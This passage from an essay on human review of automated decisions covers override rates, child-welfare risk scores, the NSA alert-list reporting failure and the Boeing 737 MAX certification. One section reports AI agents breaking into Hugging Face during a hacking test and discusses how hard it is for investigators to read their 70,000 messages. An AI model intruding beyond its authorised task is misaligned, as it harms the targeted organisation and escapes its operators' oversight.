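These rates aren't strictly comparable. Police officers using VioGén could raise the risk level but not lower it, so their override rate cannot include cases in which they thought the level was too high. In all three systems, officials also entered some of the answers the software used to calculate its result. An official who disliked the result could have changed an answer instead of overriding the result, and the override rate would not have counted that change.

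The extra work of rejecting a recommendation also matters. The Guardian reported in 2024 that Home Office officials using a tool that recommends immigration enforcement action had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but could accept one with a single click. A busy official with mild doubts will probably accept the recommendation under such a rule.

A low override rate also has two opposite explanations. The table shows two imaginary offices that each handle 1,000 cases and override the software in 20. In the first, the software is good and reviewers find all its mistakes, while in the second, the software is poor and reviewers override it at random without reading the files.

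| | Good tool, careful reviewers | Poor tool, unread files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 20 | 4 |
| Right recommendations made wrong | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 0 | 212 |

Both offices have an override rate of 2%. An inspector could tell them apart by calculating the rate separately for right and wrong recommendations. The careful reviewers override all of the wrong ones and none of the right ones, while the others override 2% of each, which shows that they cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones. This calculation requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and agencies seldom know that.

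A higher override rate doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail judges who often overrode a risk-scoring tool. When overriding it, 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions than the tool would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the tool, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked. An agency that set its reviewers a minimum number of overrides would therefore probably make its decisions worse.

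### Child-welfare staff and faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers make the comparison the inspector would need. Staff there answer calls about possible child abuse and neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Since 2016 they have also seen a score from 1 to 20 that a model calculates from county records. For a time, the fault fed the model some wrong data, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been.

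Staff changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when the score was very high and they needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation to investigate. This is encouraging, given how rarely clerks in Poland overrode their software.

The staff had a good chance of noticing a wrong score because they had heard what the caller said and could look at the family's records themselves. EU officers who rejected most of the software's matches among airline passengers were in a similar position.

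The study counted a score as wrong only if it differed from the one the model should have produced with the correct data. If the model itself rates poor families too harshly, the recalculated score has the same fault, and the comparison can't show whether staff resist it. Staff didn't resist every wrong score, but they resisted wrong scores more often than correct ones, which is better evidence of real review than any overall override rate.

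The overall rate was also high in Allegheny, where hotline staff disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. The Associated Press reported the figure in 2022, citing research from Carnegie Mellon University. Someone who saw only that figure might have concluded that the staff were stubborn or the tool was bad.

### What reviewers say they understand

Timestamps and override rates are indirect evidence of what a reviewer understood. Researchers can also ask her, but her answer may reflect only how confident she is.

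Gatowski and colleagues surveyed American state judges about both their opinions and their knowledge. The judges overwhelmingly agreed that they should screen scientific evidence, but few clearly understood error rates, and only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, which is whether a test could in principle show a theory to be wrong. Asking only for the judges' opinions would not have revealed this lack of understanding.

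Explaining a concept in an interview is harder than using it, so a judge might fail that test and still spot a bad study. In 2000, Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff tested more directly whether judges could spot one. They gave 144 Florida judges a description of a psychological study that one party wanted to use as evidence. Some judges received a sound version and others a version with a basic flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws made little difference to whether the judges would admit the study. Both surveys are more than 20 years old, and judges have had more training in science since, but that may not have solved the problem.

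Surveys about AI have mostly covered only opinions and habits. In 2024, UNESCO published a survey of judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other court staff in 96 countries. Of the respondents, 44% had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training. Many of them had presumably worked out for themselves when to trust a tool's answers, though the respondents were not a random sample, and using a tool without training does not prove that someone misunderstands it.

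The Home Office's survey of asylum caseworkers has the same limitation, because it asked whether they felt an AI summary helped them understand a case. A caseworker might well say yes after reading a summary with an omission she had not noticed. To find out what she understood, somebody would have to question her about the interview and compare her answers with the transcript.

Officials may be wrong about how they work. The Utah judges who spoke to de Figueiredo and colleagues were shocked that a warrant review could ever take less than 60 seconds, although about one in ten reviews did. The researchers suspect that nearly all judges overestimate the time they spend, but they could not test this because research ethics rules kept them from showing judges their own data. Those rules would not stop a court system from sending each judge her median review time every month.

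An agency could test understanding in a similar way. For the fraud score of 74, it could ask an official what the claimant would have scored without the new bank account (49) and how many of every 100 people with scores above 70 turn out to be honest (60). It could also mix a few closed cases with known errors into the official's ordinary work and count how many the official catches. Officials might resent secret tests, and a test should not stop a real person's payments. But airports already test baggage screeners in much the same way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

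## Investigations of approvals given to systems nobody fully understood

When an approval goes badly wrong, investigators can read the emails and drafts behind it and question the people who gave it. They can often work out what each person knew at the time, which timestamps and override rates do not show. Two American cases are especially well documented. In one, a court let an intelligence agency use telephone records under rules the agency was not following. In the other, the aviation authority certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other.

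### The telephone records and the alert list

In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a US court that usually hears only the government's side, let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect telephone records in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. Nearly all the records concerned people the FBI was not investigating. In the court's *Order* (2009), Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this would ordinarily have been reason enough to refuse. The court approved the collection because the government called the records vital to national security and proposed strict limits on their use.

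The most important limit was a suspicion standard. An analyst could search the archive only by starting from a telephone number for which specific facts gave a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to particular terrorist groups. From that number she could follow calls outwards for up to three steps. Suppose that every telephone had been in contact with 40 others, with no overlap between them:

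40 + 40² + 40³ = 65,640

One starting number could therefore bring in the records of tens of thousands of people, so it mattered a great deal which numbers qualified.

The NSA also kept an alert list of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Software compared this list with each day's new call records and notified analysts of any match. On 15 January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, and the NSA had approved only 1,935 of them under the suspicion standard. The software should not have compared the other 89% with these records.

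The agency did apply the standard at the next stage. If a match involved an approved number, the software followed its contacts automatically. If the number was unapproved, an analyst had to decide whether it met the standard before anyone could follow its contacts in the court-ordered records. NSA staff thought this was enough because the court had restricted access to "archived data", which they took to mean records already stored in the agency's databases for analysts, not those still arriving. Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". The NSA decided when to archive a record, so this reading would have let it decide when the court's rule applied.

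### How a wrong description survived for two years

The NSA had to report regularly to the court on how it followed the rules. Its reports stated that a foreign number went on the alert list only if it met the suspicion standard. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), which includes a sworn declaration by the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, shows how this mistake arose:

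- In April 2006 the NSA's inspector general's office suggested that the court's order should spell out the alert process. Nobody acted on the suggestion.
- On 25 May, the day after the first order, the staff who ran the programme sent the agency's lawyers draft procedures. A close reader could have told from them that the list included unapproved numbers. A lawyer approved the procedures the same day, adding a reminder about the suspicion standard for archived data.
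- On 12 August a senior NSA lawyer drafted the first report and described the list wrongly. He seems to have had a similar process from another programme in mind. He asked colleagues to make sure that everything in the draft was "absolutely true".
- On 18 August the report went to the court with the mistake in it. Later reports repeated it, including one in December 2008.
- On 9 January 2009 Justice Department lawyers asked at a briefing how the list worked, and realised that the reports might be wrong. They told the court six days later.

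The person who checked the August draft for the operational staff noticed that it left out the unapproved part of the list, but assumed the lawyers' description was legally correct because nobody could follow calls from an unapproved number. The lawyer, meanwhile, was relying on the operational staff to correct his facts.

Judge Malcolm Howard, who received the first report, said at a hearing that it had arrived the day before, was about 18 pages long, and that he had reviewed it. Reading it at average speed would take about 23 minutes, far longer than most of the Utah judges spent on a warrant. But even a judge who understood every sentence of the report would still have believed something false about the list.

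People at the NSA could have corrected him. Alexander listed 11 who knew, or may have known, before the January briefing that the alert list contained unapproved numbers. Five of them were on the distribution list for the reports but may not have read them. The reports also gave the wrong size for the alert list. The December 2008 report gave it as 27,090 numbers, the count from a separate table of numbers the NSA had approved. Anyone who counted the entries on the alert list would have noticed the discrepancy.

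The agency's inspector general, lawyers and compliance office all monitored the programme, and Justice Department staff had attended at least eight oversight sessions before the one in January 2009. But these overseers looked mainly at how analysts searched the archive. The inspector general's office did study the programme's controls in 2006, but the operational staff had told it that the numbers on the list were approved.

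Alexander declared that "no single person" had a complete technical understanding of the system's architecture, and that this had probably contributed to the mistake. This explanation is weaker than it seems, because several people knew the one fact the report got wrong, and correcting it did not require understanding the whole system. The Justice Department said there was no sign that anyone had meant to mislead the court. The government wrote this account partly to persuade Walton not to punish anybody, but the lawyer's request for corrections supports it.

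### What the court changed

In his order of 2 March 2009, Walton found that the court had authorised the programme on the basis of "a flawed depiction" of how the NSA used the records. The problems extended beyond the alert list. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the records using 2,373 numbers that nobody had checked against the suspicion standard, without realising which records they were searching. The NSA retrained them and changed its software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately. Two analysts then used another 280 unapproved numbers. Walton concluded that he could not accept a new technical safeguard as evidence that the NSA had solved the problem.

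He also wrote that the court could not monitor such a large programme itself, so it had to trust the government to do so, and that the court "no longer has such confidence". He let the NSA keep collecting records because the government still insisted that they were vital. But he barred the agency from searching them for intelligence unless the court approved the particular number or someone's life was in imminent danger. The judges could now decide from a few pages whether the facts about one number justified suspicion, but they still had to rely on the NSA's account of how the rest of the system worked.

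Meanwhile, a team of technical, legal and operational staff examined the whole system. They drew a diagram of how records moved through it, divided it into eight main parts and 248 smaller ones, and checked these against 93 requirements taken from the court papers. Their report, NSA (2009), lists nine new areas of concern and traces the problems to a "basic lack of shared understanding" among operational, technical, legal and oversight staff. For example, the office that audited searches had not known that one of the databases existed. About 200 analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center could also see search results that the NSA should have edited to protect Americans' identities. In 2008 the agency had disabled the button that led to these results, but anyone who had kept the web address could still open them.

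The NSA was reviewing itself, so people who had missed a problem once could miss it again. Still, the review found faults that embarrassed the agency, and the agency reported them to the court. In August the Department of Justice's *Report of the United States* (2009) described the faults as remedied. The court lifted the case-by-case requirement in September, according to a statement by the US intelligence director that a blog reproduced as *DNI Clapper Declassifies Intelligence* (2013).

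That same month the NSA told the court about more mishandled data, according to Homan and Kincaid's (2014) summary of the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that Walton called officials to a hearing on 28 September and renewed the programme on 30 October. The NSA had mapped all 248 parts and found many faults it had not known about, but it had missed others.

### The flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX

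The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. It delegates part of this work to the manufacturer's employees, who approve designs on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX differed from earlier 737s in the size and position of its engines. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS to keep the handling consistent with the older models, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

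In outline, MCAS worked like this:

1. A sensor measured the angle at which the wing met the oncoming air. If that angle is too steep, an aircraft can stall, which means that its wings no longer produce enough lift.
2. When the reading was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.
3. If the pilots corrected this, MCAS paused, reset itself and then acted again if the reading was still high.

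The MCAS software used only one sensor at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down during normal flight. An FAA review (2021) lists the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues. A Lion Air flight crashed about twelve minutes after take-off in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed about six minutes after take-off in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

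A competent engineer could understand those three steps in a few minutes. The danger came from how they combined with a faulty sensor and a surprised crew. Boeing also changed MCAS while the FAA was assessing the aircraft. It was first designed for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, where it could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved the level of pilot training said they did not.

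In June 2019 the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from NASA and several foreign aviation authorities. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing had described MCAS piecemeal, in different documents sent to separate groups, and had never presented it to the FAA as one complete function. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA could not properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying the software because it had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and limited involvement. Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts* reports that the panel also found too few FAA specialists on the project and "undue pressures" on some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

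Press accounts of the panel's report emphasise different failings. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) stresses that Boeing did not brief regulators adequately. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) adds that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system. Both may be true, and more specialists might have helped the FAA uncover what Boeing left out, since an expert is more likely to ask what happens when the sensor fails.

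The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published its own report in September 2020, written by the committee's Democratic majority staff but drawing on many internal Boeing documents. The staff concluded that the crashes had no single cause, and blamed engineers' mistaken assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not report this to the FAA.

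This is a more serious charge than the one against the NSA. If people simply misunderstand each other, a regulator can ask the engineers and lawyers to explain the system together. That works less well if one of them has a reason to keep quiet.

### Seventy thousand messages between AI agents

AI systems can now produce an investigator's file themselves. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an investigation of their behaviour in August, about six weeks after the attack. At one minute for each item, a single reader would need:

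70,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 1,167 hours

That is 146 eight-hour working days. Investigators with six weeks must divide the reading among many people, read a sample, or have software pick out what seems important. If they divide it, nobody reads the whole exchange, and a plan that the agents discussed in several places may look harmless in each. If software sorts the messages, the investigators depend on it just as a caseworker who reads only the summary of an asylum interview depends on the summary. METR is also not a public authority, so it has no legal power to make a company hand over records.

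### Divided understanding

In both American cases, reviewers understood their own part and assumed somebody else had checked how it fitted with the rest.

| Who | What they understood | What they left to others |
|---|---|---|
| NSA staff who ran the alert list | The list held unapproved numbers | Whether the court's order allowed this |
| NSA lawyer who drafted the report | The suspicion standard | Whether his description of the list was accurate |
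| NSA inspector general's office | How analysts searched the archive | Whether the numbers on the list were approved |
| Surveillance court | The contents of the report | Whether the report matched the software |
| FAA certification engineers | The documents they received from Boeing | Whether Boeing had told them of later changes |

Adding reviewers does little to prevent this kind of mistake. Suppose that each of five reviewers examines a whole system on her own and has a 50% chance of noticing a particular error. The chance that all five miss it is:

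0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

If each reviewer examines only one part of the system, all of them can miss an error in the connection between two parts. Each approval also makes the next reviewer less suspicious. At the NSA, the lawyer's approval of the procedures in May 2006 reassured the operational staff. Those staff raised no objection to the draft report in August, which presumably reassured the lawyers.

The NSA as a whole had all the facts it needed, so the case counts against any version of the institutional knowledge account that does not require those facts to inform the decision.

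It would be unrealistic to demand one person who understands everything. The NSA's system had 248 parts, and the number of pairs among them is:

248 × 247 ÷ 2 = 30,628

Most of these pairs are unrelated, but somebody has to find out which ones matter to each other. It is more practical to follow one thing through the whole system. A reviewer could trace what happens to one unapproved telephone number once a matching call record arrives. At the FAA, a reviewer could have assumed that one sensor was stuck at a high reading and asked what the software would do and what the pilots would see. The Justice Department lawyers did something similar in January 2009, when they asked how the alert list worked instead of whether analysts were following the rules. After one briefing and a few emails, they found an error that had lasted more than two years.

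A reviewer can see what goes into a machine-learning model and what comes out, but cannot read the steps between. She can still check whether the input is right and what people do with the output. Both of the American failures involved mistakes in the input or in how people used the output.

### What one case can prove

A single case can refute a general claim. The NSA's experience shows that three oversight offices, a court and sworn reports can fail to expose a false description. Unlike most averages over thousands of decisions, a well-documented case can also show how a mistake got through, because investigators can see when each person had a chance to correct it and what stopped them.

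Investigators usually choose cases because something went wrong, so they cannot tell how common it is for agencies to approve systems that nobody fully understands, or how dangerous this is. Suppose agencies approve 1,000 complex systems. Nobody fully understands 900 of them, and nine of those fail badly. Of the 100 that somebody does fully understand, one fails badly. The failure rate is 1% in both groups, so full understanding makes no difference in this example. But investigators who study only the ten failures will find that nobody fully understood nine of the systems, and they may well conclude that this caused the failures.

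Hindsight also makes it harder to judge whether better information would have changed the approval of MCAS. After two crashes, the single sensor is the obvious thing to look for in the files. In 2016 it was one design choice among thousands, and a reviewer with a complete description of MCAS might have approved it anyway. It seems more likely that a correct report would have changed the outcome at the surveillance court, since Walton imposed new restrictions within seven weeks of learning the truth.

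To find out how much it matters that each person understands only part of a system, an agency would have to examine approvals that have caused no trouble. It could pick 50 at random and ask engineers who did not work on them to compare the description in each file with the system as it runs. If 20 descriptions were wrong in some important respect, the agency would know that its reviewers had been relying on inaccurate descriptions and that it had been lucky to avoid trouble so far.
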